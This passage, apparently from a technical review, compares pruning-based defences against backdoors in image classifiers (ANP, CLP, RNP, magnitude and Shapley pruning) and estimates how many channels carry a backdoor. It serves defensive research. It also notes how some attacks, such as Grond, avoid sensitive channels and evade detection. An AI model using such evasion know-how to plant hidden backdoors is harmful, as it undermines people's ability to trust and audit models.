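Zheng and colleagues pruned every channel whose entropy was more than three standard deviations below its layer's average. Their second method, for use with clean images, pruned every channel whose divergence, computed from batch-normalisation statistics, was more than three standard deviations above the average. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor and a 10% poisoning rate, pruning by entropy lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.86% and left clean accuracy at 93.88%. The second method lowered the ASR to 1.60% and left clean accuracy at 93.60%. For some attacks, including the patch, ten clean images were enough for the second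 method.

The number of pruned channels isn't given, but the pruning rule limits it. By Cantelli's inequality, fewer than 10% of any set of values can lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and the same limit applies below it. The rule can prune at most 51 channels in a 512-channel layer. Since pruning by entropy almost completely stopped the patch attack, this network had a disabling set that took up less than 10% of every layer. The true number may be much smaller.

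The methods worked less well when the humps were close together. The Refool attack uses a simulated glass reflection as its trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, its attack success rate fell from 80.61% only to 17.07% with entropy and 23.79% with batch-normalisation statistics. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered images have more similar distributions under this attack.

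### Large changes that have little effect

Two humps or a high TAC show that a channel reacts to the trigger, but not that its reaction affects the label. Suppose the five channels in the earlier example feed directly into the class scores. The weight in this table is the channel's weight for the target class minus its weight for the correct class:

| Channel | Change in activation | Weight | Points gained by the target class |
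|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.0 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| B | +1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.50 |
| D | +0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| E | +0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Channel A accounts for 60% of the change in activation but less than 10% of the 6.25 points that the target class gains. Channel B's activation changes only a quarter as much as A's, yet it contributes nearly half the points. Channel C normally supports the correct class, so it helps the attack by becoming less active.

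TAC can also be high because of the trigger's size. A blended trigger alters every pixel, so it changes channels even in a network that was not trained on it. A high TAC is evidence of a backdoor only if it is higher than the TAC the same trigger would cause in a clean network.

TAC values aren't very stable either. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with four attacks, using five random seeds for each. The highest TAC in the last convolutional layer typically varied by about 17% from seed to seed. A modest difference in TAC between two networks may therefore be due only to chance in training.

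### Comparing the change with a clean network

Tajalli and colleagues propose a corrected measure, the TAC-UCLC product (TUP). They train a second network without the backdoor, add the same trigger to the same images, and divide the TAC of each channel in the backdoored network by the TAC in the clean one:

$$R_j = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TUP}_j = R_j \cdot \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

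UCLC is the channel Lipschitz bound, used as an estimate of the channel's influence on the output. Suppose adding the trigger changes one channel by 6 in the backdoored network and 5 in the clean one, and changes another by 3 and 0.3. The first channel has the higher TAC, but its ratio of backdoored to clean change is 1.2, compared with 10 for the second. If both have a UCLC of 2, multiplying each ratio by 2 gives TUPs of 2.4 and 20.

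The correction makes a large difference for triggers that cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, the patch and blended attacks had similar TACs of 3.90 and 3.05, but their TUPs, averaged over the layer, were 16.2 and 3.68. One would expect this gap if much of the blended trigger's effect also occurs in clean networks. TUP was also more stable than TAC, typically varying by about 7% between seeds.

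The measure has two problems. First, it compares channel $j$ in one network with channel $j$ in another, but channel numbers are arbitrary, so two networks can learn the same features in different channels. Starting both from the same random weights may help to keep the channels matched, but nothing in training ensures it. Second, the ratio can become very large just because the clean network's channel hardly changes.

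The other problem is that UCLC depends on the weights leading into a channel, not on how later layers use it. It is an upper bound on how strongly the channel can react to a change in the input, so TUP can still give a high score to a channel like A in the example, which reacts strongly but has little effect on the label.

Averaging can also hide a backdoor that sits in very few channels. An attack called DFBA edits a trained network's weights directly and uses a single channel in each layer. On CIFAR-10 its TAC was 413, compared with 2 to 15 for the other attacks Tajalli and colleagues tested, but its average TUP was 10.2, lower than the patch attack's. If one channel in a layer of 512 had a TUP of 5,000 and the rest had a TUP of 1, the average would be about 11, the same as if every channel had a TUP of 11. Estimating how many channels carry a backdoor therefore requires the individual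 values, which Tajalli and colleagues also plot for the last layer.

TAC and TUP, as Tajalli and colleagues use them, cover only the last convolutional layer, so they can miss a backdoor whose most distinctive channels are earlier in the network. A few channels there may detect the trigger before its effect spreads.

### Estimating the change without the trigger

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to estimate trigger-activated changes (TAC) from clean images alone. They use the values that feed directly into the class scores, which any successful trigger has to change. Their version of TAC distinguishes increases from decreases, so opposite changes on different images cancel out.

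*Neural Cleanse* looks for a small patch of pixels, whereas this method looks for a small shift in the last hidden layer. For each class $k$, it finds the smallest shift $s_k$ that would send every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (s_k + \hat{x}_i) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the list of hidden-layer values for clean image $i$, and $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. (The formula omits the constants added to the scores.) Each condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as class $j$ on image $i$ after the shift. Only the image hardest to move matters for each rival class, so CIFAR-10 needs nine conditions per class, however many images there are, and the problem can be solved exactly and quickly. The class with an unusually small shift is the likely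 target of the backdoor, and its shift is the estimate of TAC.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Iwahana and colleagues found that the estimated shift correlated strongly with the real TAC. They then fine-tuned the network so that clean images kept their correct labels after the shift, and reported that this removed backdoors on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet.

Their reason for looking for the smallest shift is less convincing. They argue that attackers keep triggers small to avoid detection, so the changes inside the network must be small too. Tajalli and colleagues found no sign of this across 76 backdoored networks. Attacks that altered the image less tended, if anything, to change the channels more (correlation −0.24, 95% interval −0.41 to 0.07).

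The method also can't measure how many channels the trigger changes, because the smallest shift spreads the change over every channel that could raise the target class's score. Suppose the target class needs 10 more points and two channels have weights of 3 and 1. The smallest shift raises the first channel by 3 and the second by 1, which adds 9 points and 1 point to the score. A real trigger might raise only the first channel, by 3.33, or only the second, by 10. The estimated shift would be the same in either case, since it depends only on the final layer's weights and the clean images.

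## Can backdoor channels be recognised by their sensitivity, without the trigger?

A trigger changes the label by changing the picture only slightly, so the network must amplify that small change somewhere. A defender could therefore look for unusually sensitive channels instead of estimating what the trigger does. This takes only a few clean images, and one method needs none.

A channel has high input sensitivity if a small change in the picture can change its activation a lot, and high output sensitivity if a small disturbance of the channel changes the network's output a lot. Wu and Wang look for output sensitivity, while Zheng and colleagues, in *Data-free Backdoor Removal*, look for input sensitivity.

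A channel's input and output sensitivity can differ. For example, one that reacts strongly to the picture but has little weight in later layers has high input sensitivity and low output sensitivity.

### Disturbing channels instead of images

To measure output sensitivity, Wu and Wang multiply each channel's weights and bias by numbers close to 1:

$$a_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k x + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big), \qquad |\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k| \le \varepsilon$$

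The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the disturbance, so at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for example, weights and biases can grow or shrink by up to 30%. A gradient search then chooses $\delta$ and $\xi$ for all channels together to maximise the network's error on clean images.

Wu and Wang did this to three CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks: a clean one, one with a patch backdoor and one with an input-dependent backdoor. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more mistakes than the clean one. They assigned most of the misclassified images to class 0, the target class, although no image carried a trigger and the search was not designed to favour any class. The clean network assigned its misclassified images to other classes, such as class 3.

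Their explanation is that the disturbance switches on backdoor channels that are dormant on clean images. Suppose a clean image gives a channel a weighted sum of 5 and its bias is −5.2, so the total is −0.2 and the ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.3, the weighted sum can rise to 6.5 and the bias can shrink to −3.64, which gives an output of 2.86. But if the weighted sum is 0.06 and the bias is 0.04, the output can rise only from 0.10 to 0.13. The disturbance therefore mainly switches on channels in which a large positive weighted sum and a large negative bias nearly cancel, although changes in earlier layers can add to the effect.

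Class imbalance doesn't explain the drift to class 0. Poisoning moves 5% of the other classes' images into the target class, which then has 7,250 training images against 4,750 for each of the others. A disturbed network might favour its most common class, whether or not it has a backdoor. To check, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on a dataset with extra, correctly labelled images of class 0. Its error rate under disturbance was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it assigned far fewer images to class 0 than the patch network did. They also tested SIG, a clean-label attack that uses a wave pattern as its trigger and leaves the class sizes unchanged. That network was also more sensitive than the clean ones, and it assigned most of the images it misclassified to the target class.

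### Pruning the channels that do most damage when disturbed

Wu and Wang's defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives every channel a mask $m_k$ between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), and looks for masks that minimise

$$\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \le \varepsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images and $\odot$ multiplies each channel's weights or bias by that channel's own number. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance the budget allows, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it gets most of the weight. The procedure is:

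1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from a random disturbance, and move it one step in the direction that raises the error.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined error, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 batches, then prune every channel whose mask is below 0.2.

With a budget of 0.4, the disturbance can scale a channel's weights to at most 1.4 times their original size when the mask is 1, and at most 0.4 times when it is 0. The masks therefore tend to fall furthest on channels that harm the network's predictions a lot when disturbed but otherwise contribute little to them.

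Batch normalisation rescales each channel's output to a standard range, so multiplying the channel's weights and bias by the same factor has no effect. For networks that use it, Wu and Wang instead disturb and mask the two trained parameters that scale and shift the channel after this rescaling.

With 500 clean images and no retraining afterwards, ANP gave these results on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs:

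| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.97% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.46% | 94.82% | 93.44% |
| Input-dependent, all-to-one | 98.49% | 0.88% | 93.89% | 92.62% |
| Input-dependent, all-to-all | 92.88% | 0.86% | 94.10% | 92.79% |
| Clean-label patch | 99.94% | 3.98% | 93.78% | 92.67% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.28% | 93.64% | 93.40% |

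Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average, but by 3.53 for the patch, the simplest trigger of all.

### How many channels ANP prunes

For the blended attack, Wu and Wang counted the pruned neurons, out of a total of 4,810. They varied the budget and the number of steps that the search for the worst disturbance takes before each adjustment of the masks:

| Budget | Steps | Neurons pruned | Share of 4,810 | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
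|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3% | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9% | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4% | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8% | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8% | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2% | 31.34% | 94.28% |

Pruning 233 neurons stopped the attack, but pruning 296 left an ASR of 31%. The larger set must have missed channels that the smaller one included. Wu and Wang attribute this to a strong disturbance making many more channels sensitive, so that the backdoor channels no longer stand out. At least some of the 296 were therefore pruned for sensitivity that had little to do with the backdoor, and the same may be true of the 233.

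The figure is similar for the patch attack, whose ASR became low once ANP had pruned more than 5% of neurons, or about 240. Wu and Wang also trained masks without any disturbance, minimising only the error on clean images. Pruning with those masks stopped the attack at about the same share of neurons, but clean accuracy started to fall sharply. In this network, then, the disturbance mattered more for sparing useful channels than for reaching the backdoor ones.

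Some of those 240 neurons probably weren't part of the backdoor. To stop the attack, ANP had to prune about one percentage point more of the network (roughly 48 neurons) after the full 2,000 rounds of training than after fewer rounds. Wu and Wang suspect that the masks of some sensitive but unrelated channels fall late in training. Clean networks also have sensitive channels, though the effect is much weaker.

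Wu and Wang put a patch backdoor into a much smaller network, a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Pruning far fewer units, just two channels in the second convolutional layer, lowered the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer alone left the ASR at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%. *Neural Cleanse* found the same difference between convolutional and fully connected layers.

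### Detecting a backdoored network with the same disturbance

If disturbed backdoored networks drift towards the target class, a defender can use the drift to tell whether a network has a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, built a detector on this idea. The disturbance alone gave very different results from one search to the next, which they attributed to the random starting point, so they added a second step.

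This step divides the output of the last convolutional layer into two parts. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 this output consists of 8,192 values. Write $g(x)$ for these values and $f_L$ for the scoring layer that follows. The method looks for a mask $m$ that minimises

$$L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The values that the mask keeps should give the right label $y$, and the values left over should give a wrong one. The last term penalises large masks, since otherwise the mask could keep everything. The detector then disturbs the network and scores clean images using only the leftover values. If the predictions mostly fall in one class, it reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

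Xu and colleagues tested 360 CIFAR-10 networks across three architectures, 60 of them clean and 300 with one of five backdoors. BAN classified 97.22% of the networks correctly and flagged none of the clean ones. It missed two of the backdoored ResNet-18 networks, both with a blended trigger.

The result confirms that the drift is common in backdoored networks, but it can't show how many channels cause it, because BAN disturbs all of them at once. The size of BAN's mask isn't a count of backdoor units either. For a patch backdoor, the mask values added up to 2,259 out of 8,192, but the leftover values still gave the right label almost as reliably as the kept ones (errors of 0.26 and 0.21). For an input-dependent backdoor, the mask kept 7,899 of 8,192, and the error on the leftovers was 2.25. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives an error of 2.30, so this doesn't establish that the backdoor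 sits in the leftover 4% of the layer, which may just contain very little information of any kind.

Xu and colleagues also ran ANP with its default settings and got less reassuring results than Wu and Wang had. ANP reduced the ASR to 2.13% for the patch and 0.44% for the input-dependent trigger, but only to 13.84% for WaNet, and left it at 97.24% for the blended trigger. Wu and Wang had reduced it to 0.46% on what looks like nearly the same blended attack. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.43 points in the failed run, compared with 1.38 in Wu and Wang's. A likely reason is that fewer masks fell below the cut-off of 0.2, so ANP pruned fewer channels.

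### Computing a channel's input sensitivity from its weights

Zheng and colleagues measure input sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. For a function $g$, this is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

A constant of 3 means that the output never moves more than three times as far as the input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any input:

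$$\sigma(W) = \max_{z \neq 0} \frac{\|Wz\|}{\|z\|}$$

Adding a bias doesn't affect the constant, and a ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two values further apart. When layers follow one another, their largest possible stretches multiply. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, with weights $w_k^{(l)}$, this gives the channel Lipschitz bound:

$$\mathrm{UCLC}_k^{(l)} = \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

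Suppose two earlier layers have spectral norms of 2 and 3, and two channels in the third layer have weight norms of 0.5 and 1.5. The bounds on their sensitivity are 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 1.5 × 6 = 9. The factor of 6 is the same for every channel in the layer, so a defender who compares channels only within a layer can ignore it and use each channel's own norm. ResNet-18 isn't a simple chain because it has shortcut connections, but all the channels of a convolution still receive the same input, so comparing their own norms works there too.

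The bound can be far above the real constant because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. The change that one layer stretches most may be one that earlier layers never produce. This matters even within a layer, where a channel might get a high bound for reacting very strongly to a pattern that no image can cause.

For convolutions, Zheng and colleagues also use an approximation. The exact norm requires a huge matrix that describes the filter at every position of the image, so they rearrange the filter's weights into a small matrix, with one row per input channel and one column per position in the window, and take its spectral norm. The result is no longer strictly an upper bound. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with one input channel and nine weights of 1 has a rearranged matrix with a norm of 3. But if every pixel gets brighter by 1, the filter's output rises by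 9 everywhere except at the borders, so the true constant is close to 9.

Batch normalisation is easier to include. Only two of its steps affect sensitivity, the division by the stored standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_k$ and the multiplication by the trained scale $\gamma_k$, so Zheng and colleagues merge them with the convolution:

$$\hat w_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\tilde\sigma_k}\, w_k$$

*MARS* (2025), a defence for models that many participants train jointly, uses the same ratio, $|\gamma/\sigma|$, for batch normalisation. Because the ratio divides by the stored standard deviation, two channels with identical filters and scales but standard deviations of 2 and 0.25 have bounds that differ eightfold. Channels that rarely respond to anything in training tend to have small standard deviations, so the division can raise the bound of a backdoor channel, but it can equally raise the bound of a channel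 for a rare but harmless feature.

### Where to draw the line

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) removes every channel whose norm is more than $u$ standard deviations above its layer's average:

$$\sigma(\hat W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

Here $\hat W_k$ is the rearranged filter after merging, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. If a layer has 16 channels, of which five have a norm of 0.9, five have 1.0, five have 1.1 and one has 2.5, the mean is 1.09 and the standard deviation is 0.37. With $u = 3$, the cut-off is 2.21, so CLP prunes the channel with norm 2.5.

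Now suppose one of the channels with a norm of 1.1 has 2.5 instead. The mean rises to 1.18 and the standard deviation to 0.50, which moves the cut-off to 2.69. CLP now prunes neither of the two strong channels. Such a rule works only when the outliers are few compared with the size of the layer, so it would miss a backdoor spread over enough equally sensitive channels.

On CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with $u = 3$, CLP lowered the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 points. ASR fell to 1.38% for the patch attack and to 9.88% for the input-dependent attack, which was the most resistant. On Tiny-ImageNet with $u = 5$, the average ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy by 1.04 points. CLP used no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues also compare CLP with ANP, but their ANP figures for three of the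 seven CIFAR-10 attacks match those for another defence, NAD, to two decimal places. At least some of these are probably copying errors, so the comparison is weak evidence.

CLP still seems to find backdoors at low poisoning rates, which can hide them from methods that use batch-normalisation statistics. After pruning, the patch attack had an ASR between 1.38% and 6.42% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The clean-label attack kept a somewhat higher ASR, about 10%, at the 1% poisoning rate.

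Zheng and colleagues don't say how many channels they pruned, but their rule again limits the number. By Cantelli's inequality, it can prune less than 10% of each layer for $u = 3$ and less than 4% for $u = 5$. Over all layers of a standard ResNet-18, including its shortcut convolutions, that is at most 470 of 4,800 channels for $u = 3$ and 170 for $u = 5$. On Tiny-ImageNet, CLP with $u = 5$ reduced six of the seven attacks to an ASR below 2%, so each of those six networks had a disabling set of no more than 170 channels, or 3.5% of the total.

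When Zheng and colleagues lowered $u$, which prunes more channels, the ASR collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall, so the backdoor channels tended to have higher bounds than the channels needed for the ordinary task. The margin was widest for the blended attack, where any $u$ from 3 to 5 worked, and narrowest for the clean-label attack. The best $u$ also varies with the architecture.

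*MARS* objects that CLP rests only on an observed correlation between the bound and trigger-activated change (TAC), and that pruning by the bound is imprecise because pruning too much lowers accuracy and pruning too little leaves the backdoor working. The first point is fair, since Zheng and colleagues plotted the correlation for a single network with a patch backdoor.

### Clean networks have sensitive channels too

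If backdoor channels are unusually sensitive, one would expect the most sensitive channel in a backdoored network to have a higher bound than the most sensitive channel in a clean one. Tajalli and colleagues measured this on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are the highest bounds in each ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Clean network | Patch, 5% poisoning | Patch, 0.3% poisoning |
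|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.09 | 6.59 | 7.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.92 | 4.64 | 5.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.19 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| Imagenette | 5.31 | 6.22 | 5.39 |

At 5% poisoning, the patch triggered the backdoor on almost every image. But the highest bound on any channel's sensitivity was only 8% above the clean network's on CIFAR-10, and it was lower than the clean network's on CIFAR-100. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with different random seeds, the highest bound typically varied by about 17%, so the 8% difference could easily be chance.

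A backdoor may still raise the maximum a little. Tajalli and colleagues trained 28 CIFAR-10 networks with patch, blended, WaNet and Bpp backdoors, and the lowest maximum among them was 6.04, so the clean network's 6.09 would be near the bottom of the range. But this is only one clean network, and others might well have a higher maximum.

Pruning by the bound works well even though the bound hardly distinguishes a backdoored network from a clean one. Part of the reason is probably that CLP compares each channel only with others in the same layer. Suppose the highest bound in a network is 6, in a layer where the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. That channel is only two standard deviations above average, so CLP keeps it. A backdoor channel with a bound of 3 could sit in another layer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. It is five standard deviations above average,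 so CLP removes it, although it has no effect on the network's maximum.

CLP can also work when some of the outliers aren't backdoor channels. A clean network may have just as many outliers, and if the ordinary task doesn't depend on them, pruning them all does little harm. The attack stops as long as enough of the backdoor channels are among those pruned. On this reading, the bound identifies a small set of candidates, some of which aren't backdoor channels, which would fit both sets of results. Counting how many channels CLP removes from clean networks would test this directly.

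The size of the trigger may matter as well. A channel can change by at most its Lipschitz constant times the size of the change in the image. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average size of 2.84 for the patch and 0.525 for Bpp's colour coarsening. To change by 6, a channel needs a constant of at least 2.1 for the patch but 11.4 for Bpp, so a channel that detects the patch need not be exceptionally sensitive. In line with this, the highest bounds in the Bpp networks at 5% poisoning were about 40% to 90% above those in the patch networks on all four datasets. WaNet fits less well, because its trigger is half the size of the patch but its highest bound was lower than the patch's on two of the four datasets.

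Tajalli and colleagues also ranked backdoored networks by their highest bound and by their highest TAC, and found almost no agreement between the two rankings (correlation 0.05). A high bound is therefore poor evidence that a network contains channels that respond strongly to the trigger. This is compatible with the correlation that Zheng and colleagues saw, which was across channels in the same layer of one network.

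An attacker can also train a backdoor that has no unusually sensitive channels, as with Grond, the attack introduced in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Tajalli and colleagues trained it 15 times on CIFAR-10. The ASR was at least 80% every time, and the highest bound was between 3.44 and 4.60, below the clean network's 6.09.

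## How many channels must be removed to stop the attack?

Sensitivity, dormancy and trigger-activated change only rank channels. The size of the disabling set is the number of channels that must be removed to stop the attack. For a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one defence stopped the attack by removing 41 of about 4,800 channels, and another by removing 30.

### Wiping out the ordinary task to expose the backdoor

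The figure of 41 comes from Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li and colleagues. It damages the network's ordinary skill on purpose, then looks at which filters get in the way of restoring it:

1. Take 500 clean images and train the network in reverse, changing its weights to raise the error, until accuracy drops to 10%, the level of guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and give every filter a mask, which starts at 1. Adjust the masks, between 0 and 1, to lower the error on the same images.
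3. Return to the original network and delete every filter whose mask ended below a threshold.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big), \qquad \min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y\big)$$

Reverse training on clean images mostly damages the weights used for the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network then tends to assign clean images to the target class. Step 2 has only one number per filter and can only turn filters down, so it cannot repair individual weights. Li and colleagues think the network reuses backdoor filters to make up for the lost features, which lowers those filters' masks. A simpler explanation is that these filters now push clean images towards the target class, so turning them down is a quick way to reduce the error.

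Both the reverse training and the masks matter. When Li and colleagues trained the masks on the undamaged network, the attack success rate (ASR) of the patch attack stayed at 100%. When they pruned straight after the reverse training, without masks, the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy also dropped to 40.5%.

They also varied the threshold, which shows how the attack fails as pruning proceeds:

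| Channels deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Nearly all of the fall in attack success happens between 23 and 41 deletions. As with pruning by clean activation, the channels may carry the backdoor redundantly, or the first 23 deletions may have been unnecessary. Deleting only the 18 channels removed in that range would show which explanation is right.

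In another version of the experiment, Li and colleagues deleted fixed percentages of the network's channels. Deleting 1% removed 48 channels, which confirms that they calculated their percentages from a total of about 4,800.

Across twelve attacks, RNP deleted between 28 and 155 channels, or 0.6% to 3.2% of the network's channels. Li and colleagues also ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on the same attacks, and it deleted more channels than RNP every time, from 42 to 199. ANP deleted 94 channels for the patch attack, whereas Wu and Wang had needed to delete about 240 with the same method. Evidently the count can change by more than half with the trained network and the settings, even when the attack and the method are nominally the same.

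RNP keeps deleting channels until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, so an attack can have a high channel count just because its network tolerates a lot of pruning. Li and colleagues' counts therefore don't establish their conclusion that complex attacks, such as clean-label attacks and WaNet, create more backdoor channels than simple ones.

### Thirty channels for every attack

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted 30 channels from every network, a number they fixed in advance. They call them neurons, but their method has one mask per filter, so the units are channels.

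The idea is to look for filters with large weights that do little for the ordinary task. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights unless they help to lower the error. If a filter is large but hardly affects clean accuracy, it is probably large for some other reason, such as a backdoor. The central step of the method therefore penalises the size of whatever the masks keep:

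$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\theta),y\big) + \lambda\sum_k m_k\|w_k\|_2$$

With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the value used in the experiments, removing a filter of norm 5 lowers the penalty by 0.0025. If removing it raises the error on clean images by 0.001, its mask value falls. Removing a filter of norm 1 that raises the error by the same amount lowers the penalty by only 0.0005, so that filter stays.

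Some attacks produce backdoor filters that aren't especially large. Li, Jiang and Yi first train the network in reverse on clean images, as RNP does, to shrink the ordinary filters and expose the backdoor ones. They also compute a second set of masks on the original network to protect the filters that clean accuracy depends on most.

On CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, deleting 30 channels brought the ASR below 4% for eight of ten attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The exceptions were DFST, which uses a change of image style as its trigger, and LIRA, which learns its trigger during training. Their ASRs were still 20.4% and 9.72%, respectively.

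These results suggest that complex attacks don't necessarily occupy many more channels than simple ones. For the clean-label attack, RNP deleted 103 channels and left an ASR of 8.87%, while deleting 30 here left 0.62%. In the feature-collision attack, where the poisoned images resemble another class inside the network, RNP deleted 155 channels to reach 1.80%, while deleting 30 here gave 1.87%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups trained their networks separately, but much of the difference between RNP's counts probably comes from its ranking and stopping rule. Since 30 was a fixed setting, the easier attacks may require fewer deletions.

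### Crediting channels for what they do together

Deleting channels one at a time can miss those that back each other up. Suppose channel A detects the trigger, and channels B and C each pass its signal on to the target class. Deleting only B or only C changes nothing, because the other still passes the signal on. Someone testing single deletions would therefore conclude that only A matters.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. Imagine deleting the channels one after another in some order, and crediting each with the drop in ASR at the moment it goes. The Shapley value of channel $i$ is its average credit over all possible orders:

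$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[\mathrm{ASR}\big(S_i^O\cup\{i\}\big)-\mathrm{ASR}\big(S_i^O\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_i^O$ is the set of channels that remain just after $i$ is removed in order $O$. Three channels can be removed in six orders. The attack stops at the removal of A in four of these orders, B in one and C in one, so A has a value of 2/3, and B and C now get some credit, with a value of 1/6 each.

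A real network has too many removal orders to try them all, so Guan and colleagues sample about 50. In each order, they stop removing channels when the ASR drops below a cut-off such as 20%. After the first 30 orders, they place promising channels near the front more often. Of the 50 channels this method ranked highest, 46 were among the top 70 in an estimate that used 5,000 orders. The researchers compute the ASR with a reconstructed trigger, as in *Neural Cleanse*, and need only one clean image per class.

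Guan and colleagues stopped the attacks by deleting about 1% of neurons. After deletion and a little fine-tuning on the same few images, the ASR of a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.57% to 0.06%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.05% to 85.63%. They give no absolute count, but their network is based on VGG-11, which has no shortcut connections. The standard VGG-11 has 2,752 convolutional channels, so 1% would be about 28, though their network may be a different size.

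One weakness of the ranking is that it also gives high scores to channels that are essential to all of the network's predictions, because removing them stops the attack by breaking the network. This kind of pruning reduced accuracy more when Guan and colleagues had no clean images and used artificial ones. They then computed a second Shapley value for clean accuracy and deleted channels that scored high for the attack and low for the ordinary task.

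### Zeroing weights instead of whole channels

A channel can contribute to both clean classification and the backdoor. When Li, Jiang and Yi deleted filters one at a time, some deletions raised the error on clean images and also weakened the backdoor. Deleting such a filter lowers accuracy on clean images, so removing only part of it might work better.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, tried this. They also train the network in reverse on clean images, but they rank channels by how far their weights move:

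$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\hat w_{ki}-w_{ki}\big|$$

When Lin and colleagues trained the network in reverse, the channels whose weights changed most on clean images also tended to change most on triggered images, so a defender can find them without the trigger. Lin and colleagues take the top 15% of these channels, pool their weights, and set to zero the 70% of those weights that changed most.

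The test used PreAct-ResNet-18, a version of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. For four attacks, including the patch, working with weights reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero but lowered clean accuracy to between 81% and 83%. Zeroing whole channels until the attack stopped lowered clean accuracy further, to between 70% and 76%. This difference fits the idea that some channels serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

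Fifteen per cent of a network this size is about 700 channels, far more than 30 or 41. Lin and colleagues can delete that many because they retrain the network afterwards, which brings accuracy back to about 91%. Deleting 15% is reasonable for a defence, but it gives only a very loose upper limit on how many channels carry the backdoor.

### The counts side by side

All these networks had an all-to-one backdoor, except that the feature-collision attack in the RNP experiments targeted images of only one class. Only the Shapley results include fine-tuning.

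| Method | Attack | Network and data | Layers searched | Units removed | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
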